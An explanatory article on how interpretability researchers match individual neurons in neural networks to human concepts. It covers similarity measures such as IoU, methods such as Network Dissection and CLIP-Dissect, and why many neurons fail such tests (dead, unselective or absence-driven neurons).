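# Why some neurons match no human concept, and how to choose the concepts to test them against

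## What it means for a neuron to match a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of computing units called neurons. Engineers choose the training data and the goal, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers until it does the task well. Nobody chooses what any single neuron responds to, so interpretability researchers try to work this out after training. In neuron identification, an early and still popular approach, they take one neuron at a time and search for a human concept, such as "dog" or "past tense", that describes when it is active.

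The search works well for some neurons and badly for many others. A bad result may mean that the neuron does nothing, that it responds to several unrelated things, or that the list of concepts lacks the right entry. Telling these cases apart requires a fairly exact definition of a match, which takes a few terms to state.

### Neurons, activations and concepts

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. ReLU, a common choice of function, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. In a toy example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), the previous layer supplies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A neighbouring neuron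 with large negative weights gets a sum of about −3 from the same three numbers, so its activation is zero.

In convolutional networks, which process images, the unit is a filter that slides over the whole picture and outputs a map with one number per location. Some researchers call this map a channel and keep the word "neuron" for a single position in it, but most work on explaining neurons treats the whole channel as one neuron. In language models, a neuron produces one activation for every word or word fragment. One layer of BERT base, an early language model, has 768 such neurons (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi's 2021 survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*).

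A single activation is almost no evidence of what a neuron responds to, so researchers run the network on a large collection of inputs, called the probe dataset, and record the neuron's activation on each one. They then compare these activations with concepts, which are properties of inputs that a person can name and recognise. For text, Sajjad and colleagues give the examples of words ending in "ed", gerunds and names of cities. The comparison requires a mathematical definition of a concept. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function that returns 1 for inputs with the property and 0 for all others. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) also allows values in between, which stand for the probability that the concept is present.

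A method's candidate set is the set of concepts it may choose from. If f is the neuron, C the candidate set and sim a measure of similarity, the method labels f with the concept c in C for which sim(f, c), calculated on the probe dataset, is highest. The label therefore depends on the candidate set, the similarity measure and the probe dataset, and a poor choice of any of them can make it wrong.

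### Three choices behind a label

Some published methods for testing whether a neuron matches a concept show pictures to paid raters, others use annotated datasets, and others ask a language model to guess activations. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined 19 methods and showed that nearly all reduce to a formula that compares two lists of numbers, each with one entry per input. One list records how active the neuron is, and the other records how far the concept is present. The designer of a method therefore has to choose how to summarise the neuron's activity, how to determine the concept's presence, and which similarity measure to use.

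The designer of a test chooses whether to record a neuron's activity per pixel, per word, or once per image. To get one number per image, Bykov and colleagues average the neuron's activation map. The designer can then use the activations as they are or apply a cut-off that counts only the strongest as "yes". A cut-off makes the results easy to read but discards information. Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures on neurons whose correct label they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Measures that used raw activations were somewhat better at ranking correct labels above wrong ones. The researchers suspect that no single cut-off suits every neuron.

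Human annotation is the classical way to determine where a concept is present, but it is slow and covers only what the annotators had on their list. A second model can replace the annotators. CLIP-Dissect, a method from 2023, uses the network CLIP to rate how well each image fits each of 20,000 common English words. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied it to image models in *From Colors to Classes*. No one has to label anything, but CLIP's mistakes affect the result, and Bykov and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on a model that is itself unexplained. Researchers can also generate new images from the prompt "dog" and use those as the examples of dogs. However, Oikarinen and colleagues point out that other images may contain dogs too, and nobody has marked them.

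The similarity measure sounds like the most technical of these decisions. It can change which label wins, as a small example below makes plain.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for much of the later work. Its probe dataset, Broden, combined five existing image collections. In most of the images, people had marked pixel by pixel which object, part or material was visible. Scenes and textures had one label for the whole image, and each pixel also had one of eleven colour names.

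The procedure then ran as follows for each neuron of a convolutional layer. The researchers fed in every image and recorded the neuron's activation map. From all values at all locations they computed the level that this neuron exceeds only 0.5% of the time. They enlarged each map to the size of the annotations and marked every pixel at or above that level as active. This turned the neuron into something like a crude outline-drawing program, and they could ask how well its outlines fit those of the annotators. For every concept they computed the intersection over union, or IoU:

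IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the concept is present) ÷ (area where at least one of the two holds)

The researchers summed the intersection and the union over the whole dataset before dividing, so each pair of neuron and concept got one intersection-over-union (IoU) score. They left out images with no labels in the concept's category, so that a texture neuron's score would not drop because of images nobody had checked for textures. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. If several concepts passed, the researchers kept the one with the highest score.

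A threshold of 0.04 looks very lenient on a scale that runs to 1, partly because a neuron cannot score high if it is active on a much smaller area than the concept covers. A neuron that is active on 0.5% of all pixels cannot score more than about 0.10 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every active pixel falls on the concept. The neurons that Bau and colleagues show on their project page score between roughly 0.09 and 0.29. The threshold is still a convention. When they moved it, the ranking of networks stayed stable but the number of neurons that counted as detectors changed, so any statement about how many neurons are "interpretable" depends on the threshold.

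To test whether people found the automatic labels convincing, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with the strongly activating regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They included only neurons for which people had already agreed on an interpretation. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The researchers attributed the poor first-layer result to Broden having few colours and textures, which makes it an early example of a problem with the candidate concepts rather than the neurons.

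Their 2020 revision used the same method with two changes, which Feucht and Bau describe. A segmentation model, which predicts what each pixel shows, replaced the annotators, and the active region grew to the top 1% of activations. The same method works for text, with sentences in place of pixels. A threshold determines whether the neuron counts as active on each sentence, and the concept is either present in that sentence or absent.

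### The same neuron, vague or clear

Suppose a probe dataset contains 10,000 image patches and a neuron is active on 100 of them. "Dog" is present in 400 patches, and the neuron is active on 80 of those. "Bulldog" is present in 90, and the neuron is active on 75 of those.

Two simpler measures help to read the example. Precision is the share of the neuron's active patches that show the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's patches on which the neuron is active. (The literature is not consistent: Yan and colleagues use the words in this way, while Oikarinen and colleagues swap them, because they think of the concept as predicting the neuron.)

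| Label | Patches with the concept | Overlap with the 100 active patches | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 400 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80 ÷ 420 = 0.19 |
| bulldog | 90 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 75 ÷ 115 = 0.65 |

If the candidate set contains "dog" but not "bulldog", a neuron that fires only on bulldogs looks like a vague dog detector that misses four dogs in five. With a threshold of 0.2, it would count as matching no concept. Adding "bulldog" to the set makes it a rather clear detector, even though its activations are the same. Bau and colleagues warned that a neuron matching a concept missing from the Broden dataset will score badly, even if a person could describe it well.

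Precision is biased toward broad concepts, which is why "dog" scores higher than "bulldog" in the precision column. A broader concept can never have lower precision than a narrower one inside it, so "animal" would score at least as high as "dog", and "thing" higher still. This matters because the most common way to check a label measures only precision. People are shown the images that activate the neuron most strongly and asked whether the label fits. Recall is biased toward narrow concepts. A neuron for pets is active on every dog, so the label "dog" has perfect recall even though it leaves out cats.

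Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. In the first, they took a neuron with its correct concept and removed half of the concept's labels at random, which made the concept too narrow. In the second, they added random labels until the concept was twice as large, which made it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Averaged over vision and language settings, precision did not drop for any neuron after the additions, and recall dropped for only 46% of neurons after the removals. IoU dropped for 94% of neurons after the removals and for nearly all after the additions. Four other measures also passed: the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Most of the failures involved rare concepts. When almost every input lacks both the concept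 and the activity, a wrong label barely changes the score of a measure that counts agreement on those inputs. The researchers regard passing the tests as necessary for a good measure, but not sufficient.

### Degrees of having learned a concept

An IoU of 0.65 means that a neuron matches a concept partially, but we can't tell from it how the two differ. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs that have it, and a neuron as the set of inputs that activate it. Whether the neuron has learned the concept then depends on how the two sets are related. The paper distinguishes three relations of increasing strength.

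A neuron detects a concept if it is active on all inputs that have the concept, apart from exceptions whose total probability is zero. It may also be active on other inputs, so a neuron that is always on detects every concept. A neuron separates the concept if, within the data, it is active on the inputs that have the concept and on no others. A neuron approximates the concept if the two disagree on at most a small portion ε of all possible inputs, including kinds that the dataset does not contain, under some chosen weighting of those inputs. Zhang and colleagues state all three definitions for groups of neurons that are active together, with the single neuron as the simplest case.

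By these standards the neuron in the example does not even detect bulldogs, because it misses 15 of the 90. We can measure how far it is from separating them by counting disagreements. It misses 15 bulldog patches and wrongly includes 25 others, which together make up 0.4% of the dataset. For "dog" the count is 320 plus 20, or 3.4%. These percentages make the neuron look better than it is, since a neuron that never activated would disagree with "bulldog" on only 0.9% of patches. No count on the probe dataset can establish approximation, because a neuron could separate bulldogs perfectly from the other 9,910 patches and still respond to something outside the dataset, such as a crumpled cushion.

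The geometry also explains why a single neuron may be unable to match a concept perfectly. A ReLU neuron divides the space of its inputs with one flat boundary and is active only on one side. Zhang and colleagues prove that one neuron can separate a concept if and only if such a boundary can put all examples of the concept on one side and everything else on the other. In a test with artificial clusters on a plane, a single neuron reached an F1 score of 1 for a cluster at the edge. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single neuron scored 0.41, and seven neurons active together scored 0.89. Their experiments used the units of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations in a more readable form, but the definitions also apply to ordinary neurons. So a low score can occur even when the right word is in the list and the network holds the information,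 because no flat boundary separates the concept from everything else.

### The best match always exists

A method that picks the highest-scoring concept labels every neuron, because "none of these" is not an option. If a neuron is active on 100 of the 10,000 patches at random, a concept present on 400 patches will overlap with it on about 4, for an IoU of 0.008. With a thousand unrelated concepts of that size in the list, the highest-scoring one will overlap on 11 or 12 patches and score above 0.02. The problem is worse in real images, because neighbouring patches resemble each other and accidental overlaps come in clumps. Bykov and colleagues raised this concern about Network Dissection, whose labels often rest on small positive scores.

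Yan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough probe dataset, the winning label comes close to the best label in the candidate set. This guarantee holds even if every candidate is poor, so more data does not remove the problem. The guarantee is also loose for datasets of realistic size. The IoU of 0.65 for "bulldog" is computed from the 115 patches where the neuron is active or the concept is present. With 1,000 candidates, the error margin from their formula is about 0.21 in either direction at 95% confidence.

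The usual remedy is a minimum score. CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron a label and a similarity score, and Dorszewski and colleagues added a cut-off because not every neuron can have a clear label. The method's inventors had suggested a fixed value of 0.16, but scores shift with the candidate set and the probe dataset, so Dorszewski and colleagues used each layer's average score instead. This makes layers and models comparable but does little to prevent empty labels, because some neurons score above average even in a layer where no neuron matches anything. It is still standard practice to give each neuron the highest-scoring concept. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a recent labelling method for image models, does this and then checks the label on images generated from it. One check compares the neuron's response to these images with its response to random ones, because a neuron that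 fires strongly for its label may fire just as strongly for many other prompts.

A statistical test gives the minimum score a firmer basis. Bykov and colleagues compare the neuron's activations on inputs with and without the concept, and calculate how often a difference of that size would arise by chance. For one neuron of an image model, a deliberately poor label failed the test with a p-value of 0.35, while the labels their method had chosen all had p-values below 0.005. Such a test suits a label proposed in advance. If the label is instead the best of many candidates, the threshold must be stricter the more candidates there are. Bykov and colleagues had 1,473 available, made up of ImageNet classes and broader categories, and about 74 of these would pass at the usual 0.05 level even for a neuron with random activations.

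Knauer and Rodner (2026) made that correction in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*. They examined TabPFN, a model for tabular data, on hospital emergency records, using diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each of four prediction tasks, they searched all 2,304 neurons for the strongest pair of neuron and code. They scored each pair by how high the neuron ranked among all neurons for that code, and by what share of the neuron's total association with the codes fell on that one. After correction for the number of pairs, the strongest pair was significant in two of the four tasks. In one of the other two, the neuron in the strongest pair carried more information about transport accidents than any other neuron in the network, but its corrected p-value was 1.00 because it was also associated with many other codes. The test assumes that neurons and codes are independent of one another, which Knauer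 and Rodner acknowledge is not quite true of layered networks and hierarchical codes.

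## How many neurons fail the tests

The published share of a network's neurons that match a clear concept ranges from under 1% to well over half. Much of that variation comes from differences between the tests. The clearest example is a very small layer, because researchers published the result for every neuron in it.

### One layer of 64 neurons

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, trained a convolutional network, ResNet50V2, to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms and highways. It classified about 86% of the validation images correctly. They then tried to label the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer, choosing candidate labels from a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia.

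They used concept induction, a method from formal logic, to search a set of that size. It takes positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, and looks for a class that contains all the positives and none of the negatives. For each neuron, the positives were images that produced at least 80% of its highest activation, and the negatives were images that produced at most 20%. The program worked from lists of the objects that annotators had marked in each image, not from the pixels, and these objects were matched by name to the Wikipedia classes. A label could also join two classes, so "mountain, bushes" means that both are present. When no class separated the two groups perfectly, the program returned the best approximations, each with its coverage, the share of positives and negatives that the label sorts correctly.

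Fourteen of the 64 neurons stayed at zero on every image. The other 50 received labels, and 48 of these had a coverage of 0.98 or more. Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each label and ran the network on most of the results. They counted a label as confirmed if its neuron was active on at least 80% of these images. Only 20 of the 50 labels (40%) passed.

Neuron 1 was labeled "cross_walk". It was active on 165 of 186 new crosswalk pictures (88.7%) and on 28.9% of the pictures fetched for other labels. The crosswalk pictures that didn't activate it were mostly computer-generated, and the pictures that wrongly activated it tended to show other kinds of road. Neuron 60 was labeled "paper_towels, jar", with a coverage of 0.999, but it was active on none of the 87 new pictures.

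Coverage could be that misleading because the negatives far outnumbered the positives. If two images activate a neuron strongly and 1,200 do not, a label that applies to none of the images is still right about 1,200 of the 1,202, for a coverage of 0.998. Neuron 60 was active on only about 1% of the pictures fetched for other labels, so it probably had very few positives. With 2 million classes and their combinations to choose from, some label will nearly always fit a handful of pictures.

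These percentages count a neuron as active when its output is above zero. A caption in the 2026 article gives the cut-off as 80% of the neuron's peak, but a later table in that article lists the same figures as activation above zero. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) does too.

### Moving the bar

The researchers call their 80% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They also labelled the same layer with CLIP-Dissect, which chose from its 20,000 common English words, and with GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in strongly and weakly activating images and proposed how the two groups of images differed. The second column of numbers below gives the researchers' counts, and the other columns are calculated from their published percentages.

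| Source of the labels | Active on ≥75% of the label's images | ≥80% | ≥90% | ≥80%, and on fewer than half of all other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 24 | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 27 | 20 | 15 |

So the number of neurons with a confirmed concept lies anywhere between 3 and 27, for one layer with fixed weights.

The last column matters most because the 80% rule ignores what else a neuron responds to. Neuron 43 passes with the label "central_reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway) because it was active on 95.5% of those pictures. But it was also active on 85% of the other pictures, and it would have passed with the label "mountain" too, at 99.4%. Neuron 23, labeled "fire_escape", was active on 61% of its own pictures and 18% of the rest. It fails, although it distinguishes its concept much better than neuron 43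 does. Eleven of the 50 neurons responded less often to pictures of their own label than to the other pictures.

Dalal and colleagues did account for the other pictures in a second check. They used a rank test on held-out images to check whether each confirmed neuron was more strongly active for its own label than for the rest. Nineteen of the 20 concept-induction labels passed at the 5% level. The exception was neuron 0, "building", which had been active on 89% of building pictures and 72% of the others. The test is fairly weak, since neuron 43 passes it easily and a neuron can be more active for its concept on average while still being active for nearly everything.

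GPT-4 does best in every column, partly because of the kind of label it proposed. Most of its labels were whole scenes, such as "Kitchen" or "Living Room". The network had learned to distinguish these classes, and the layer sits just before the output, so we would expect its neurons to respond to them. GPT-4's 27 confirmed neurons share 14 labels. Dalal and colleagues prefer concept induction because it produced 19 different labels for its 20 neurons. Someone who wants to know what a neuron adds to the kitchen decision learns little from the label "Kitchen".

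Across the three methods, 33 of the 50 active neurons have at least one confirmed label and 17 have none. The result can also depend on which of a method's suggestions is tested. For neuron 50, concept induction's first label, "night_table", failed with 66%, while "pillow", another of its top three, reached 99%.

None of these shares applies to the rest of the network. Dalal and colleagues chose the last hidden layer because earlier layers respond more to lines, textures and colours, which a hierarchy of Wikipedia classes describes poorly. Bau and colleagues had the same problem with Network Dissection. Raters agreed with its labels far less often in the first layer than in the last.

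### Error margins

Because even confirmed neurons respond to many other things, Dalal and colleagues give each label an error margin, the share of images without the concept that still activate the neuron beyond a given level. They calculate it at four levels: zero, and 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's peak. For neuron 1 and crosswalks, the margins are 28.2%, 6.8%, 1.5% and 0.5%. For neuron 43 and central reservations, they are 85.0%, 58.0%, 19.7% and 2.9%. A strong activation is therefore much better evidence of the concept than a weak one, though the table does not show how many images with the concept also fail to reach the higher levels.

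Several neurons together detect a concept better than one. Neuron 54 alone was active on 70% of pictures without a skyscraper. The combination of neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 was active on only 13% of those pictures but still responded to 81% of pictures with a skyscraper.

The researchers interpret the margins too generously. Neuron 62 exceeds 20% of its peak on 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of its buffet detections at that level are wrong. This ignores how rare buffets are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet and the neuron exceeds that level on all ten. It will also exceed it on about 123 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten of its detections will be wrong. The margin is a false-positive rate, so a user also needs the concept's frequency to know how far to trust a detection.

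The margins also came from web pictures, so Dalal and colleagues checked them on 1,050 images from their training dataset, which paid workers had annotated further. At the lower levels, the share of false alarms was mostly smaller than on the web pictures, as they had hoped. At 60% of the peak, it was larger for 18 of the 33 concepts. For crosswalks at the 20% level, it rose from 6.8% to 16.4%. The researchers say the comparison validates their margins. That seems right for many concepts at low levels but wrong for the crosswalk neuron.

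### Two minutes per neuron

Language models have far too many neurons for such a table, so researchers sample them. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and rated a sample of the neurons. For each neuron, a rater spent one to two minutes looking for a theme in about 20 text snippets where the neuron fired heavily, with the firings highlighted. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

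The aim was to compare two architectures. In the new one, each neuron's value is multiplied by its softmax weight, a number that is large for the strongest neurons in the layer and close to zero for the rest. Strong neurons therefore suppress weak ones, so the values 4, 1, 4, 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2, 0. If a concept is spread evenly over four neurons, with a value of 1 on each, all four values shrink to a quarter. Training should then favour representing each concept with one neuron. The raters, who also co-wrote the paper, saw 60 neurons from each version at five model sizes, in random order and without knowing which version they came from.

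In models of 1 to 40 layers, changing one function and adding a normalisation step after it raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% in ordinary transformers to about 60%. The models performed about as well as before. Normalisation alone gave about half of the gain in the one model where Elhage and colleagues tested it separately. However, they suspect that it lets some concepts that are spread across neurons get through in small activations, where the raters would not have noticed them.

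In the largest pair of models, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons each, the difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models stand for more sophisticated ideas, which a rater may not recognise within two minutes. If so, the count depends partly on how long raters spend on each neuron.

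The share of neurons that fail depends on the rater. Three raters followed the same written instructions, but one passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. Afterwards, it seemed that the stricter rater had been less willing to ignore small activations.

A more serious problem is that the raters judged each neuron by its strongest activations. A neuron that responded to music at full strength and to a dozen unrelated things at half strength would still pass. The raters also didn't see text about music on which the neuron stayed silent, unless it was in the same snippet as a strong activation. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that a neuron whose strongest activations shared one theme would usually keep to that theme in its weaker ones, but further experiments made them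 doubt this, especially for networks designed to have clean top activations. The 60% is therefore best read as the share of neurons whose strongest activations have an obvious theme.

### Scoring without words

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced a measure that needs neither a human rater nor a label. They started from an experiment in which people see two sets of images, one that strongly activates a unit (usually a channel) and one that barely activates it. People then see two new images and choose which activates the unit more. If they can do this reliably, the unit's behaviour must make some sense to them, even if they can't put it into words.

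The automatic version replaces people with a model of visual similarity called DreamSim. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating sets, q⁺ and q⁻ the two new images, and s(q, E) the average similarity between an image and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ( α · { [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)] } )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is a constant fitted to human results. Each square bracket measures how much closer an image is to the strong set than to the weak one. If this is the same for both images, p is 0.5, which is pure guessing. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

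Zimmermann and colleagues checked the score against human results for 767 units from nine vision models. The results came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which collected more than 130,000 responses. Across units, the score's correlation with the human results was 0.80, and noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. For two networks, the researchers then picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units among those nobody had tested. As predicted, 236 new participants found the first group far easier than the second.

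Without human participants, they scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Every model's average score fell in a middle range, clearly above chance and below perfect. More accurate models tended to have lower-scoring units, and within single models, scores tended to fall as training went on. Scores also varied with a layer's position and width. The 2023 study found no meaningful relation in the human data between how rarely a unit fires and how easy it is to understand, even though units that rarely fire might be expected to be easier because they respond to something specific.

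The study sets no pass mark, so it doesn't yield a share of failures. Zimmermann and colleagues also excluded units whose activation never changes. The new images come only from the very top and bottom of a unit's range, like the snippets in the Anthropic ratings, so a unit that responds consistently at the top of its range but not in the middle gets a high score.

Later work has kept the graded approach. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces one score for how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and another for whether they contain several distinct themes, because a single score would blend the two. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the score of Zimmermann and colleagues to vision networks and three language models, replacing visual similarity with word embeddings for the language models. The inputs to the language models were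 single common words, which limits what the test can find. For example, Elhage and colleagues described a neuron that fires on numbers only when they count people, a pattern that isolated words would not reveal.

### Less than one percent

The lowest count comes from tabular data. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) examined a newer version of TabPFN, with 24 layers of 192 neurons, on the same emergency records as an earlier study. In that study, Knauer and Rodner found that most neurons were neither strongly tied to a diagnostic code nor specialised in one. The most specialised neuron they reported had only 73% of its total association on a single code.

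The new study counts a neuron as a match for a code if its saliency and selectivity are both statistically significant. Saliency is the strength of the statistical dependence between the neuron's activations and the code. Selectivity is again that code's share of the total over all codes. To find out what chance would produce, Knauer and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the sets of codes among patients. They kept each patient's set intact, so related diagnoses stayed together. This removes the assumption of independence that had weakened the earlier test. After they corrected for the number of neuron-code pairs, less than 1% of the 4,608 neurons passed, or at most 46. These neurons came from early, middle and late layers, so the layer seems to matter less than it does in image networks.

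TabPFN and the language model were tested differently, so the results don't show that TabPFN is fifty times harder to interpret. A TabPFN neuron had to beat chance for a specific code on a fixed list, while a rater judging a language model's neuron could accept any theme that came to mind. Selectivity also depends on the length of the list. A neuron tied equally to every code has a selectivity of 0.042 among the 24 broadest codes and 0.003 among the 354 most detailed ones, which is why the significant pairs fell into two clusters. The list contained only diagnoses, so a neuron that tracked a patient's age or heart rate would fail even if it did so precisely.

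The results may also depend on what the researchers counted as a neuron. Elhage and colleagues rated units at the activation function. The ordinary function acts on each unit separately, and theirs favours the strongest units in the layer, so in both kinds of network there is some reason to expect a concept to be represented by a single unit. Knauer and colleagues counted the 192 numbers that each layer of TabPFN passes to the next. In the transformers that Elhage and colleagues describe, one could rotate such a set of numbers and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the output. If TabPFN is similar, a concept could lie along almost any direction in the space of those 192 numbers, and there would be little reason to expect a single neuron to represent it.

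## Inactive neurons and neurons that do not detect anything

Some neurons would fail these tests even if the list included every human concept. A neuron may never fire, or it may fire about equally on everything. It may also depend on what is missing from the input, or its role may be visible only in the network's output. These neurons all get low scores, but other, fairly simple tests can tell them apart.

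| Kind of neuron | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Its activation is zero on all or nearly all inputs | Record it on more data and on more varied data |
| Unselective | It is active, but hardly more on its best inputs than on ordinary ones | Compare its strongest activations with its median |
| Absence-driven | Its activation falls when a certain concept appears | Insert the concept into inputs that activate the neuron strongly, and compare the fall with that from a random insertion |
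| Output-side | Its activity has no obvious theme in the input but changes the output in a consistent way | Fix its activation at its average and measure how the output changes |

### Inactive neurons

A neuron that uses ReLU can become "dead", meaning that it gets stuck at an output of zero. Training corrects each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the network's error. If a neuron's sum is well below zero on every training input, a small change to its weights leaves its output at zero, so the weights get no correction. A single overly large correction can cause this, and the neuron recovers only if changes in earlier layers raise its sum above zero again.

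Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted silent neurons, meaning neurons that never fired, in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens (words or word fragments) from sources such as Wikipedia, computer code and legal texts. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons were silent. The silent neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited number of simple patterns, such as single words, so a large model has more neurons there than it needs. The design of the network also matters, as the 350-million-parameter model, which unlike the others applies normalisation after each block rather than before, had no silent neurons.

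A silent neuron may not be dead, since it could respond to something too rare to appear in the data. If the tokens were independent random draws, silence on 20 million of them would rule out, with 95% confidence, any firing rate above about one in 7 million. A neuron just below that limit would still fire about 150 times in a billion tokens. But real text isn't an independent sample, and a neuron for a language missing from the collection could fire constantly on text in that language. The 14 of 64 neurons that stayed at zero in the study by Dalal and colleagues may not be dead either, since the study used photographs of only ten kinds of scene.

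A neuron can also look dead because the test texts are too short. While searching for dead neurons, Voita and colleagues found some that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. Others fired only before or after a certain position, out of a maximum of 2,048. A neuron that fires only beyond the thousandth token would look dead on a probe dataset of short snippets. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons fired on regularly spaced ranges of positions and together covered every position. Because these neurons all track position, a person reading the words they fire on would find no theme.

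A ReLU neuron is inactive when its output is zero. Many language models use smoother functions such as GELU, which almost never output exactly zero, so researchers need a cut-off below which a neuron counts as inactive.

### Unselective neurons

Every active neuron has 20 images that activate it most, even if they activate it hardly more than an average image does. In that case, a method that labels the neuron from those 20 images will describe noise. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove such neurons before labelling and bad labels afterwards.

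For each neuron, they divide the 99th percentile of its activations by the median, and keep the neuron if the ratio exceeds a threshold, usually 10. A neuron with a 99th percentile of 2.0 and a median of 0.1 has a ratio of 20 and passes. A neuron with a 99th percentile of 1.5 and a median of 0.5 has a ratio of 3 and fails.

They then crop the top 20 images to the regions that activate the neuron most and group the crops by visual similarity, since a neuron may respond to several things. For each group, CLIP picks the two best-fitting concepts from the candidate set as labels. An image generator then produces pictures of each concept. A label's activation rate is the share of its pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, which suggests the second label is wrong.

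In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the average activation rate was 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect using the same list of 3,000 common words. Much of this difference may come from the verification step, which discards every label with a below-average activation rate and then recomputes the average over the rest. This raises the score even if no label improves. For example, four labels with rates of 40%, 60%, 90% and 100% average 72.5%, and discarding the first two raises the average to 95%.

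Ji and colleagues also tested versions of their method with some steps removed:

| Steps used | What the method discards | Average activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 45.57% |
| Selection and grouping | Unselective neurons | 72.87% |
| Grouping and verification | Labels with low rates | 77.90% |
| Selection and verification | Both | 81.52% |
| All | Both | 86.29% |

Every version that scores higher than CLIP-Dissect discards neurons or labels. The only version that keeps all neurons and labels scores 12 points below CLIP-Dissect. Verification alone accounts for 13 points of the method's 28-point lead. There is no version with grouping alone, which would show whether grouping produces better labels for the same neurons. Ji and colleagues don't report how many neurons or labels they dropped, or whether they applied the same filter to CLIP-Dissect's labels.

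The output layer allows a fairer comparison because the correct label of each output neuron is known. There, the two methods score almost the same: the average similarity to the true class name is 0.791 for the new method and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. The main benefit of the new method is probably that it leaves doubtful neurons unlabelled, which is useful but is not the same as finding better descriptions.

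The ratio can also miss very selective neurons. The probe dataset has 1,000 classes with 50 images each, so each class makes up 0.1% of the images. A neuron that fired on only one class would have a 99th percentile of zero, so the ratio would miss it.

### Neurons driven by the absence of a concept

Suppose a neuron has a positive weight from a detector of floppy ears and a negative weight from a detector of spaniel snouts. It will be most active on dogs with floppy ears and no spaniel snout. Its top images will all show floppy ears, but we won't be able to tell from them that spaniel snouts reduce its activation, because images with those snouts rank lower.

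ReLU makes the problem worse because it turns sums of −0.1 and −5 both into zero, so an input that strongly suppresses the neuron looks the same as one that only fails to excite it. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the sum before the activation function and looks for the image patches that make it as low as possible, whereas most methods look for patches that make it high.

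Their second tool is a change to attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel raised or lowered an output. Researchers usually compute the attribution for the class a picture belongs to. If the absence of spaniel snouts is evidence for "Irish setter", this approach misses it, because pictures of Irish setters contain no spaniel snout to highlight. Hesse and colleagues also compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other classes. In a picture of a spaniel, the snout then gets a negative value.

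One experiment tested whether this matters in real image classifiers by pasting a small patch into a random corner of the 100 images that most activated each neuron in a late layer. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the neuron's least activating patches. In ResNet-50, the three values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was weaker in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with values of −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas produces labels that contain a logical NOT, but pasting in the concept that follows the NOT lowered the activation barely more than a random patch did.

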